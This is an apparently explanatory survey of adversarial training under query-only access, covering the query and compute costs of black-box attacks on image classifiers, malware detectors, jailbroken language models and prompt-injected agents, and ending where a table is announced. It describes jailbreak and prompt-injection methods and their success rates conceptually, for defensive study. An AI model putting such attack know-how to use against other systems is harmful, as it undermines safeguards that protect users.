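# Adversarial training with query-only access: the cost of generating attacks and the limits of coverage

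## What it means to train against attacks found by queries

Adversarial training hardens a machine-learning model against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered or written to make the model give a wrong or forbidden output. Developers produce such inputs themselves, attach the correct answer to each, and train the model on them. The US standards agency NIST (2025) dates the first adversarial examples against spam filters to 2004. It lists adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as three classes of defence that have proved resilient.

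Most research on adversarial training has used image classifiers whose developers could see everything inside the model. They compute an attack from the model's gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel to increase the error. Without a gradient, a developer has to send the model an input, read the output and try a different input. Each trial is a query, which takes time or costs money.

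### A malware detector

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, met this problem with a detector of malicious Windows programs. An attack on such a detector has to be a program file that still runs and does its damage. Their attack tool, AIMED, makes a few changes to a file and runs the result in a sandbox (an isolated virtual machine) to check that it works. If it does, other software turns the file into a list of numbers called features, and the detector classifies that list. A genetic algorithm then evolves further variants. Processing one file took one to two minutes on average, so the researchers generated training attacks from only 1,500 malware files, which would take 25 to 50 hours if processed one after another.

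A gradient would not have spared them this work, because at best it shows how to change the list of features, and no formula turns a changed list back into a working program. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019), by Pierazzi and colleagues, treats this as a general obstacle wherever attacks must be real objects. Editing a file to shift one feature tends to shift others, and the paper calls these by-products "side-effect features". *PAD* (2023), another paper on malware detection, adds that the step from file to features is not differentiable, so gradient methods cannot run from end to end.

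### The objective and the risk it stands for

To train against attacks, researchers must first define the attack space, which is the set of all altered inputs that an attacker could use. For images, they often allow any change that alters no pixel by more than a small amount ε. Altered malware must keep its function but need not resemble the original, as Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) point out in *How to Train your Antivirus*. For language models, the definition may not refer to an original input at all. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, treat prompts mainly as triggers for harmful content, which the model should not produce whatever the prompt.

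Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard mathematical form:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{z\in A(x)} L(\theta,\, z,\, y)\Big]$$

Here *x* is an input, *y* its correct label and θ the model's parameters. The set *A*(*x*) contains every permitted altered version of *x*, and *z* is one of them. The loss *L* measures how wrong the model's answer is, and 𝔼 is the average over the input distribution.

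Computing the maximum inside the brackets means searching, for each training input, for the permitted alteration that raises the current model's loss the most. Mądry and colleagues searched with projected gradient descent, which starts from a random point near the original image, repeatedly takes small steps in the direction that raises the loss, and moves the image back into the permitted set whenever a step leaves it. They took 40 steps per image for handwritten digits and seven for small colour photographs.

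The minimization outside the brackets is ordinary training. The developer replaces the original input with the altered one, keeps the correct label, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. The updated model has new weak points, so the developer searches again.

The robustness a model gains from adversarial training depends on how well the attack searches for damaging examples. Mądry and colleagues restarted their multi-step attack 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the resulting losses clustered tightly, which suggests that a single run usually came close to the highest loss a gradient method can find. When they trained instead against a weaker one-step attack with large permitted changes, the model overfitted to the narrow set of examples that attack produces and had no robustness to the multi-step attack. A defender with a limited number of queries cannot run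 100,000 restarts, and so has much less assurance that the attack used in training is strong enough to avoid this failure.

The expected value that training tries to minimise is the robust risk. Its population form averages over every input the model could meet, and nobody can compute it. Developers work with the empirical form, which averages over the *m* training inputs they have:

$$R_{\text{emp}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\;\max_{z\in A(x_i)} L(\theta,\, z,\, y_i)$$

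A low loss in training can therefore mislead in several ways. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, separate the error that comes from having a finite sample from the error that comes from training on a smaller attack space than the attacker uses. Hu and colleagues add the error of an inner search that misses the worst alteration. Write *S* for the attack space used in training, *T* for the attacker's larger one, and *R*<sub>found</sub> for the average loss on the attacks that the search really found. The pieces then add up:

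$$R^{T}_{\text{pop}}-R^{S}_{\text{found}}=\underbrace{(R^{T}_{\text{pop}}-R^{S}_{\text{pop}})}_{\text{new alterations}}+\underbrace{(R^{S}_{\text{pop}}-R^{S}_{\text{emp}})}_{\text{finite sample}}+\underbrace{(R^{S}_{\text{emp}}-R^{S}_{\text{found}})}_{\text{imperfect search}}$$

For the malware detector, the new alterations are edits that AIMED cannot make. The finite sample is the 1,500 files, out of all the malware in circulation, and the search error is the successful edits to those files that the genetic algorithm missed. Hu and colleagues argue that adversarial training for language models has dealt well enough with search error but neglected the limits of the finite sample. Their argument concerns methods that search with gradients. When every trial is a query, a fixed query budget must be divided between searching each input and covering more inputs, so a more thorough search of each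 input leaves queries for fewer of them.

### Three kinds of limited access

People say that a defender "can only query" in three quite different positions.

The malware researchers could train their detector as they liked and lacked only a gradient from the real object to the verdict. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues were in a similar position with a commercial antivirus model that classifies reports of what a program did in a sandbox. They trained a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns by trial and reward, and allowed it to make only changes that a working program could produce. After several rounds of attack and retraining, the attack success rate fell from about 100% to about 0%. This result holds for the set of changes they had defined, and they warn that hardening a model against one kind of change can weaken it against others.

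Developers of tool-using agents share this position. An agent here is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, for instance to read email or query a database. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies prompt injection, in which an attacker plants an instruction in material that the agent retrieves. The developer can inspect every weight, but the agent alternates between writing text and calling tools, and no gradient passes through a tool call. In all these cases the defender can still do full adversarial training, with fresh attacks against each new version of the model, for as long as the query budget lasts. Dyrmishi and colleagues' detector was a random forest, a model built from many decision trees, which has no gradients. If the model is a neural network, the defender can still use the gradients inside it. Hu and colleagues, for example, perturb the numerical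 vectors that represent the words of a prompt. This search takes little computation, but the perturbed vectors need not match any text that a person could type.

A customer who fine-tunes a hosted model can't see its weights or gradients, but can query it, collect the attacks that succeed, write the answers it should have given and submit them as training data. OpenAI's interface has offered supervised training on example answers, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning. Each new round of attacks requires another training job, so generating attacks in a few large batches is more practical than regenerating them continually. Other providers set their own terms, but OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning platform and has closed it to new users, according to its *Supervised fine-tuning* guide. Existing active customers can start training jobs until January 6, 2027,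 according to the notice quoted in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a post on the company's forum.

Sometimes the defender cannot change the model at all, perhaps because its owner will not share it. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *How to Robustify Black-Box ML Models?*, note that end-to-end adversarial training is then impossible, and instead train a denoiser that cleans each input before the fixed model receives it. They compute the denoiser's gradients exactly but estimate the fixed model's gradients by changing its input slightly and comparing the outputs, so training the defence itself requires queries. This method is related to adversarial training but is not strictly an example of it, since the denoiser learns from random noise and not from worst-case alterations.

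### What comes back from a query

NIST distinguishes score-based attacks, which use the model's confidence in its answers, from decision-based attacks, which use only the final label. With scores, a searcher can see that a failed attempt came closer than the last one and continue in that direction. A label alone doesn't show this progress, because it changes only when the attack crosses the boundary between two answers. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) showed in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* that attacks remain possible with few queries, partial scores, or labels alone.

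Many commercial services return scores for only the few likeliest labels. In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 attacks on image classifiers and found only one designed for that case. They built a better one that used the top label's score, but an existing attack that ignores scores still beat it for most query counts. Extra feedback reduces the number of queries needed only if an attack can exploit it.

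Agents usually give attackers the least informative feedback, because the planted instruction either takes effect or does not. The attack generators that He and colleagues examine learn from groups of attempts, each scored 1 for success and 0 for failure, by reinforcing the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt in a group fails, none scores above average, and the generator learns nothing from that group.

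### Fixed attacks and attacks that respond

Dyrmishi and colleagues generated one set of malware attacks, added it to the original data and trained the model again, a procedure known as adversarial retraining. The defender runs the attack queries only once, but every training attack targets the old model, and the new one may have weaknesses that none of those attacks exploit. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues repeated the cycle several times, a compromise between generating attacks once and regenerating them throughout training.

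The same distinction applies to testing. A static attack is fixed beforehand, while an adaptive attack changes in response to the defended model's answers. (He and colleagues note that some authors instead use "adaptive" for an attacker who knows which defence is in place.) Against agents, the strongest adaptive searches can need hundreds of runs for each task, so He and colleagues use them to test a finished model and consider them impractical for producing thousands of training examples. Defenders often have to train on weaker attacks than a determined attacker can use against a single target.

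### What counts as an unseen attack

An attack is unseen if its method or strategy produced none of the training examples. Papers use the term more loosely, and their results are hard to compare without knowing how much the test attack differs from the training attacks.

The smallest departure from the attack used in training is a stronger run of the same method. Mądry and colleagues trained their digit classifier against 40-step attacks with one starting point. They measured its robust accuracy, the share of attacked inputs it still labelled correctly. This was 93.2% against the training attack and 89.3% against an attack with 100 steps and 20 starting points. A new method may also search the same attack space. Against an attack with a different loss function, the classifier scored 94.0%. Accuracy soon dropped sharply once the permitted change to the input exceeded the size used in training.

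New kinds of alteration are a harder test. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), Kang, Sun and colleagues built a set of image attacks that included simulated fog and snow, and found that the defences of the time gave little robustness to them. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), Laidlaw and colleagues report that robustness from training on small pixel changes did not carry over to a more diverse set of attacks. Laidlaw and colleagues' own method did better, but Dai and colleagues point out that its training attack was the strongest tested and already contained a large portion of the others. Dai and colleagues reserve "unforeseen" for an attacker whose permitted alterations include all those used in training and more.

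For language models, the corresponding distinction is between an attack's wording and its strategy. He et al. define a strategy as a way of overriding the user's instruction, and thousands of differently worded attacks can share one. A test prompt with new wording may therefore use a strategy already seen in training.

### Cost, coverage and robustness

The queries, computing time or money needed for each attack determine how many training examples can be generated within a budget. Coverage is the share of the attack space that those examples represent, and it has no single agreed measure. Dyrmishi and colleagues measure how widely attacks spread through a model's internal representation, Hu and colleagues measure how similar the attack texts are to one another, and He and colleagues count the strategies that appear. Two training sets of the same size, generated with the same resources, can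 differ greatly on any of these measures.

Defenders want models that are robust to unseen attacks. Researchers report robustness as robust accuracy for classifiers and as attack success rate for language models and agents, but both figures cover only the attacks that the testers tried. A model that stops every static attack in a test may still fail against an adaptive attack that uses a few hundred queries.

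## How many queries one adversarial example takes

A developer with access to a model's weights can compute the gradient for an input with one forward pass and one backward pass, however many pixels the input has. Someone who can only query the model has to estimate the gradient from its outputs, and the number of queries this takes grows with the size of the input.

### Replacing a gradient with queries

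The simplest method changes one input value at a time. An image has *d* values, one for each pixel and colour channel, and the searcher computes the loss *L*(*x*) from the model's scores. The searcher raises value *i* by a small amount *s* and queries the model, then lowers it by *s* and queries again. The difference gives the slope for that value:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\approx\frac{L(x+s\,e_i)-L(x-s\,e_i)}{2s}$$

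Here *e*<sub>i</sub> is a vector with 1 in position *i* and 0 everywhere else. Estimating the gradient takes two queries for each input value, so an input with *d* values takes 2*d* queries. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values and needs 6,144 queries. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values and needs 536,406.

That covers a single step. The seven-step attack that Mądry and colleagues used in training on small colour photographs would take 43,008 queries per image by this method. According to Ilyas and colleagues, the image-recognition company Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries in 2018, after a free allowance. At that rate, one step on the larger image would cost almost $1,300. Querying the unaltered image once and reusing the result, instead of querying each lowered value, would roughly halve the number of queries.

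Ilyas and colleagues avoided this expense with a method called natural evolution strategies. It draws *n* random directions *u*<sub>1</sub>, …, *u*<sub>n</sub>, each a list of *d* independent numbers from the standard normal distribution, and moves the whole image a little way forwards and backwards along each:

$$g=\frac{1}{2sn}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[L(x+s\,u_i)-L(x-s\,u_i)\big]\,u_i$$

This takes 2*n* queries, regardless of *d*. When *s* is small, the bracket divided by 2*s* is the slope of the loss along *u*<sub>i</sub>. The sum therefore gives a large weight to directions along which the loss rises steeply and a negative weight to those along which it falls. The average of *g* over all possible draws equals the true gradient, but an estimate from only a few draws is very noisy.

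A short calculation shows how noisy. Suppose the true gradient has length 1, and let *a*<sub>i</sub> be the slope along *u*<sub>i</sub>, which is then a standard normal number. The part of *g* that points along the gradient is the average of the *a*<sub>i</sub>², which is about 1. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular to each other, and each has a squared length of about *d*. When *n* is much smaller than *d*, the squared length of *g* is therefore about *d*/*n*. Dividing the useful part by the total length gives the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient:

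$$\cos(g,\nabla L)\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{d/n}}=\sqrt{\frac{n}{d}}$$

A cosine of 1 means perfect alignment and 0 means none. With *n* = 50 and *d* = 3,072, the searcher uses 100 queries instead of 6,144 and gets a cosine of about 0.13. On the 299-by-299 image, the same 100 queries give a cosine of 0.014, and reaching 0.13 would take about 8,700 queries.

Combining the same query answers more cleverly would hardly improve the gradient estimate. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) states that the best estimate from a set of directions is the projection of the true gradient onto the space they span. For *n* random directions in *d* dimensions, the cosine similarity between that projection and the true gradient is also about √(*n*/*d*).

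A poor estimate of the gradient is often enough for an attack. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) took 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, and moved every pixel value up or down by a fixed amount. The direction matched the sign of the true gradient for a random 20% of the values and was chosen at random for the rest. One such step made the classifier mislabel more than 60% of the images.

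The square-root rule also assumes that the searcher knows nothing about the gradient beforehand. *Prior Convictions* points out that the searcher usually knows two things, that gradients at successive steps of an attack are similar, with a cosine of about 0.9, and that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradient values. An attack that used both facts needed 1,117 queries on average against ImageNet images, compared with 1,735 for natural evolution strategies. With both attacks limited to 10,000 queries, it failed on 4.6% of images, and natural evolution strategies failed on 22.2%.

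### Random search

Some attacks do not use the gradient. The widely used Square Attack draws a square of random size, position and colour, adds it to the image at the largest permitted strength, and queries the model once. If the square has moved the score towards a wrong answer, the attack keeps it. Otherwise, it discards the square and draws another. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) explains that the attack uses squares because convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier, are particularly vulnerable to square patches.

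Square Attack is still competitive. In *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026) ran it on 9,498 CIFAR-10 images, each 32 by 32 pixels. It fooled an ordinary classifier on every image, with a median of 67 queries. Their own attack also succeeded every time, with a median of 50. It trains two small models for each image, one to propose alterations and another to predict how the classifier will score them. Between queries, it updates the first model 120 times and the second 40 times, so it needs fewer queries but more local computation.

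The same attack can send several alterations at once. Sending eight at a time reduced the average number of calls from 107 to 24 but increased the total number of queries. This would suit a defender constrained mainly by waiting time, but not one who pays per query.

### Attacks that see only the label

With labels alone, neither method above has anything to measure on most images. Decision-based attacks get round this by working at the boundary between two classes, where a small change can flip the label. An early version wandered along the boundary at random. HopSkipJump, which Ma and colleagues describe among the later methods, proceeds more systematically:

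1. It starts from an image that the model already labels wrongly, such as a photograph of something else.
2. It moves this image towards the original by binary search, querying the midpoint and keeping whichever half contains the change of label. Ten queries locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the starting distance.
3. At the boundary it tries small random changes, with one query for each. Changes that leave the label wrong get a plus sign and changes that restore the right label get a minus sign. Their signed average estimates which way leads deeper into the wrong class.
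4. It takes a step that way and searches back towards the original image, which usually leaves it closer than before. It repeats the cycle until the remaining difference is small enough or the queries run out.

Another family of attacks, known as ray search, looks for the direction from the original image in which the label changes at the shortest distance. Measuring that distance along one direction takes a binary search of several queries, but checking whether a new direction is better than the current best takes only one. The attack moves the original image by the current best distance along the new direction and checks the label. If the label is already wrong there, the new direction is better.

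This saves queries but makes the gradient estimate less accurate, because each answer shows only whether a direction is better, not by how much. Ma and colleagues calculated that with *q* such comparisons, the expected cosine between the estimated and true gradients of the distance is about √(2*q*/π*d*), or 80% of the value that exact slopes would give. Fifty comparisons on a 32-by-32 image give a cosine of about 0.10 and take 50 queries, plus those needed to measure the current best distance.

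### Query counts from 2018 to 2026

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) estimated that their method used roughly 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than earlier methods, which needed millions for each ImageNet picture. Their paper, *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, was the first version of the 2018 paper on limited queries. The table compares the 2018 results with three attacks from 2026, all on undefended ImageNet classifiers. "Chosen" means the attack had to produce one particular wrong label, and "any" means every wrong label counted as a success. The permitted change is the most any pixel value could move, on a scale from 0 to 1.

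| Attack | What a query returns | Wrong label | Permitted change | Success rate | Median queries when successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, 2018 | All scores | Chosen | 0.05 | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Ilyas and colleagues, 2018 | Top label and its score | Chosen | 0.05 | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Ilyas and colleagues, 2018 | Label only | Chosen | 0.05 | 90% | 2.7 million |
| Krone and colleagues, 2026 | All scores | Any | 0.05 | 100% | 79 |
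| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | Label only | Any | 0.05 | 100% | 39 |
| Yuan and colleagues, 2026 | Label only | Chosen | 0.2 | 40.2% | 645 |

In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) save queries mainly by choosing a better starting direction for their ray search. They compute it from the frequencies in the image itself, which takes no queries, and it reaches the decision boundary at a much shorter distance than a random direction does. The older HopSkipJump attack succeeded on only 23% of the same images within 3,000 queries. On Google's commercial image-labelling service, one version of the new attack succeeded on every test image with a median of 21 queries.

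The fall from 2.7 million queries to 39 exaggerates the progress, because causing any wrong label is much easier than causing a chosen one. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that aim for a chosen label, allowing four times as much change to each pixel as Ilyas and colleagues had and stopping at 5,000 queries. The attack still failed on most ImageNet images when given one example picture of the target class, but succeeded on 77.4% when given 30. Which goal matters depends on the defender's problem. Ordinary adversarial training looks for whatever alteration raises the loss most, so any wrong label will do. In a malware detector with two classes, the goals are the same because there is only one wrong label.

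Medians also don't show how many queries the hardest inputs take, so a defender who wants an attack on every training image has to estimate the total from the mean. The 2017 paper reported a mean of 24,780 queries for its attack with full scores, more than twice the median reported the next year for the same kind of attack. Krone and colleagues found that the hardest 5% of images for Square Attack took 2,779 queries each on average against one ImageNet classifier.

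An adversarial example takes many more queries to generate if it must also survive changes such as rotation. In the 2017 paper, images that had to keep fooling the classifier when rotated by up to 30 degrees took an average of 3.78 million queries each.

### Hardened models cost more to attack

All the figures in the table come from undefended models, which is where adversarial training starts. As training succeeds, further attacks become harder to find. Krone and colleagues tried their attack on 100 CIFAR-10 images and one of the most robust published classifiers. It succeeded on 18, as did a gradient attack with the same number of steps. The successful searches averaged 1,117 queries, but the other 82 each used all 10,000 queries allowed. Counting the failed searches, each adversarial example took an average of about 47,000 queries, compared with 107 on the undefended classifier.

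The pattern is similar for attacks that receive only the predicted label. The attack in *GuidedRay* succeeded on 81% of CIFAR-10 images within 5,000 queries against an undefended classifier, and on 5.7% against an adversarially trained classifier of the same type. Liu and colleagues' attack succeeded on about 22% of CIFAR-10 images within 1,000 queries against an adversarially trained model.

When a search fails to change the predicted label, training can still use an altered image that raises the loss, if the model returns scores.

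### Surrogate models and batch attacks

A defender can use just one query per attempt by crafting each attack on a surrogate, a similar model whose gradients are visible, and then sending it to the target. In *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019) found that 63.6% of attacks crafted on a group of three surrogates also produced the chosen wrong label on the target for CIFAR-10, but only 3.4% did for ImageNet.

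Attacks that fail to transfer from a surrogate model can still serve as starting points for a search with queries. Suya, Chi and colleagues used them this way and reduced the average number of queries per adversarial example from 1,203 to 276 on CIFAR-10 and from 18,797 to 14,430 on ImageNet. Against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, there was almost no gain until they switched to adversarially trained surrogates, which raised the share of attacks that transferred from 10.1% to 40.7%. A surrogate therefore has to share the target's weaknesses, which change as the target becomes more robust. A defender who trains only on attacks that transfer also misses those that work on the target but not on the surrogate.

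Researchers disagree about whether a surrogate's gradient is useful during the search. Suya, Chi and colleagues found that the gradients of surrogate and target were almost perpendicular, and abandoned the idea. *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (2019) biases the random directions towards the surrogate's gradient, and Ma and colleagues add that gradient to the set of directions they test. The square-root rule suggests how both sides could be right. A surrogate gradient with a cosine of only 0.1 is nearly perpendicular to the true one, yet it is as informative as about 2,700 random directions on a 299-by-299 image and about 31 on a 32-by-32 image.

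Suya, Chi and colleagues also studied batch attacks, in which the searcher has many starting images and wants as many successes as possible from a fixed number of queries. Some images need far more queries than others, so the order in which they are attacked matters a great deal. The easiest tenth of their ImageNet images took 1,522 queries each, while the average for all the images was 14,828. The searcher doesn't know in advance which images are easiest, but the loss from one preliminary query to each image predicts this well. Against the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, finding ten more adversarial examples took about 26,000 queries in random order and 1,248 when the images with the most promising loss came first.

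Attacking the images that need the fewest queries suits an attacker, who needs only a few successes. The drawback for a defender is that these images are already the closest to being misclassified, so the resulting training set is large for the number of queries used but provides little information about inputs that are harder to attack. Varied starting points can be worth the extra queries, however. Yuan and colleagues generated sets of 200 candidate directions for CIFAR-10 images and found that 73% of the sets contained a working direction when the candidates were very similar, compared with 98% when they were diverse.

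### Why a query to a language model costs more

Attacks on language models try out whole prompts, because a prompt is made of words and can't be moved a tiny distance in a random direction. Each trial takes more work than classifying an image. The target model generates its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, often hundreds in total. The response comes without a label, so a second model, the judge, has to classify it as forbidden or not. In many attacks, a third model then uses the result to generate the next prompt.

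Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, convert these steps into a common unit, the number of arithmetic operations. Passing *L* tokens through a model with *N* parameters takes about 2*NL* operations, so one step of an attack costs about

$$c_{\text{step}}\approx\underbrace{2N_{M}L_{\text{gen}}}_{\text{target}}+\underbrace{2N_{J}L_{J}}_{\text{judge}}+\underbrace{2N_{A}L_{A}}_{\text{attacker model}}$$

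*L*<sub>gen</sub> is the length of the response, *L*<sub>J</sub> the length of the text given to the judge, and *L*<sub>A</sub> the number of tokens that the attacker model reads and writes. A target with 7 billion parameters that writes 250 tokens uses 3.5 trillion operations. A judge with 8 billion parameters that reads 2,000 tokens uses 32 trillion. By this formula, deciding whether an attack worked can take nine times as many operations as running it.

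Ehghaghi and colleagues compared template, rewriting and gradient attacks. A template attack disguises a request with ready-made templates and needs no attacker model, so the last term is zero. A rewriting attack uses an attacker model to revise the prompt after each response. Both need only queries. A gradient attack also needs the target's weights. At every step, it computes a gradient and tests 128 candidate changes. The paper counts each step as 131 passes over about 100 tokens, roughly 50 times the computation the target needs to write one response.

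The table covers attacks on three sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models, using 200 harmful requests and up to ten steps for each. It gives the average computation, in trillions of operations, at which an attack had succeeded on half the requests. The share that succeeded within ten steps is in brackets.

| Parameters in the target | Template attack | Rewriting attack | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
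| 0.5 billion | 8.2 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 20.0 (99%) |
| 3 billion | 13.4 (98%) | 33.9 (97%) | 173.7 (81%) |
| 7 billion | 22.8 (94%) | 38.9 (97%) | 399.7 (73%) |

The gradient attack took 20 times as much compute on the largest model as on the smallest, while the template attack took only 2.8 times as much. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects against attacks that need a lot of compute but does little against those that need less. However, much of the 20-fold increase comes from running a model with 14 times as many parameters. Success rates are better evidence of whether the larger model is more resistant, and they fell noticeably only for the gradient attack.

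The absolute totals are less reliable than the comparison. A single call to the judge should take about 32 trillion operations by the paper's formula and token counts, which is more than several of the totals in the table. If every step included a judge call of that size, the gap between low-compute and high-compute attacks would narrow.

A defender with query-only access can directly use only the attacks that take few resources. The gradient attack has to be run on a surrogate model, which makes it much less effective against the target. Attacks optimised on another open model succeeded on 15% of requests against an 8-billion-parameter target, and extra computation did not raise that rate. The template and rewriting attacks succeeded on nearly every request within ten queries. The experiments used small models with ordinary safety training and did not include leading commercial systems or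 attacks that adapt to a defence.

The computation needed for an attack also varied with the subject of the request. On a 4-billion-parameter model with additional safety training, the template attack needed about five times as much computation to reach 50% success for harassment and bullying, the harm category that required the most, as for cybercrime, which required the least. A defender who uses the same amount of computation on every category will therefore collect many more successful attacks in some than in others.

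## What attack generation costs over a whole training run

Adversarial training needs many attacks, and it needs new ones as the model changes. For a run with *R* rounds of attack and training, the total cost is

$$C=\sum_{r=1}^{R}\left[\frac{n_r}{p_r}\,(q_r\,c+v)+u_r\right]$$

In round *r*, the developer wants *n*<sub>r</sub> new attacks. A share *p*<sub>r</sub> of attempts succeed, so this takes *n*<sub>r</sub>/*p*<sub>r</sub> attempts. Attempts, including failed ones, use *q*<sub>r</sub> queries on average, and each query costs *c*. Checking one result costs *v*, and updating the model at the end of the round costs *u*<sub>r</sub>.

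For an image classifier, checking takes almost no work because the returned label already shows whether the attack succeeded. For malware, checking includes running each altered file in a sandbox. For a language model, *c* includes having the judge read each response.

If a training set has 50,000 images and every attack succeeds after 1,000 queries, one epoch takes 50 million queries and 100 epochs take 5 billion. At Clarifai's 2018 price of $2.40 per 1,000 queries, the attacks would cost $120,000 per epoch and $12 million for the run. A developer with access to gradients could use the seven-step attack of Mądry and colleagues, which takes seven forward and seven backward passes per image, or 70 million passes in total over the run.

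### Later rounds cost more

The example assumes a constant query count and success rate, but as the model becomes more robust, attacks take more queries and succeed less often. At the rates Krone and colleagues measured, 50,000 successful attacks would take about 5.4 million queries against an undefended classifier and 2.3 billion against a robust one. If the classifier returns scores, the developer could instead try each image once and keep the most damaging version found. This would take about 420 million queries against the robust classifier, at 8,400 per attempt.

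The trend is similar for language models. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) used GCG, the gradient attack whose computation Ehghaghi and colleagues measured. As the models went through fine-tuning and adversarial training, GCG needed longer additions to the prompt, more steps and sometimes a hand-made starting point. Each search took an average of 12 hours on an A100, a data-centre GPU.

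### Refreshing attacks and reusing them

A developer could avoid these later rounds by generating every attack at the start. *MixAT* (2025) tested this with a method that trains language models on rewritten harmful requests and adds small changes to the requests' numerical representation. The paper measures the share of 40 harmful requests that succeed with at least one of several attacks. When all the training attacks came from the original model, this rate rose from 12.5% to 25% for Zephyr-7B, a difference of only five requests, and from 25% to 52.5% for Llama3-8B, a difference of eleven.

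*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) similarly found that a model trained against fixed attacks soon gave almost no harmful answers to them but did poorly on other benchmarks. One trained alongside a changing attacker learned more slowly but ended up more robust.

R2D2, a method from *HarmBench* (2024), is a compromise between fixed attacks and completely new ones. It keeps a pool of 180 attacks and updates them during training:

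1. At each training step, it picks eight attacks from the pool and runs five more GCG steps on each against the current model.
2. It trains the model to refuse these eight prompts, and also trains it on ordinary conversations to keep it useful.
3. Every 50 training steps, it restarts 20% of the pool from scratch to keep the attacks varied.

A run of 500 training steps took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours. Generating one GCG attack from scratch took 20 minutes on one A100, so eight fresh attacks at every step would have taken about 1,330 GPU-hours. The pool reduced the compute at least tenfold, but it also weakened the attacks. The run used 20,000 search steps on roughly 500 different attacks, or about 40 each, whereas *MixAT* uses 500 when it tests a model with GCG.

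Three versions of GCG had an average success rate of 5.9% against the R2D2 model, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat. The gains in robustness were smaller against attacks unlike GCG, including those in which an attacker model rewrites the prompt.

### R2D2 compared with perturbing embeddings

*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) replaced the search over tokens with a search over embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. Ten gradient steps move these vectors a limited distance to make a harmful answer more likely. The model then learns to refuse despite the change.

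Updating one R2D2 attack takes five search steps, each with 513 forward passes and one backward pass, for a total of 2,570 passes. An embedding attack takes 20 passes, so the R2D2 update takes 128.5 times as many. This ratio already includes the saving from the pool, without which each attack would need a full 500-step GCG run of about 257,000 passes.

Only five of the 2,570 passes compute a gradient. The others test candidate changes, so most of the search is trial and error even for a developer with full access. Ehghaghi and colleagues likewise found that varying the compute they assumed for a backward pass by a factor of two changed their GCG estimate for large models by only about 1%.

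Xhonneux and colleagues put the computation for a whole R2D2 training run at 299 times that for CAPO, a version of embedding training that learns from preferences between answers. By the same counts, R2D2 takes 708 times as much computation as CAT, their other version, which also trains on ordinary conversations. Both figures assume that R2D2 trains for 2,000 steps with 32 attacks per step, which is 16 times as many attack updates as *HarmBench* describes. With the *HarmBench* settings, the ratios would be roughly 19 and 44.

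Other researchers used different measures. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, compared GPU-hours. *MixAT* estimated prices for rented hardware. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, estimated the number of arithmetic operations for classifiers built on language models.

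| Measure | R2D2 | Cheaper method | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes per attack (Xhonneux and colleagues) | 2,570 | 20 (CAT or CAPO) | 128.5 |
| Passes per run (Xhonneux and colleagues) | 165.6 million | 553,000 (CAPO) | 299 |
| Passes per run (Xhonneux and colleagues) | 165.6 million | 234,000 (CAT) | 708 |
| Seconds per training step (Xhonneux and colleagues) | 1,567.8 | 3.2 (CAT or CAPO) | 490 |
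| GPU-hours per run (Sheshadri and colleagues) | not given | not given (embeddings and hidden layers) | 36 |
| Operations per training example, 8-billion-parameter model (He, Lin and colleagues) | 3,750 trillion | 185 trillion (CAT) | 20 |
| Hardware price per run (*MixAT*) | $192 | $20 (CAT) | 9.6 |

The ratios differ partly because the runs had different settings, and partly because counting passes doesn't account for parallel processing. A GPU can test many candidate changes at once, so 500 passes do not take 500 times as long as one. Sheshadri and colleagues found a ratio of over 700 when they counted passes, but only 36 in GPU-hours. But for a developer who pays for each query, the pass count is the better measure of cost.

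Training with less compute did not make models less robust overall. The table shows the attack success rates that Xhonneux and colleagues reported on 40 harmful requests. The genetic attack evolves a set of prompts. The last column shows the share of harmless requests that the model answered.

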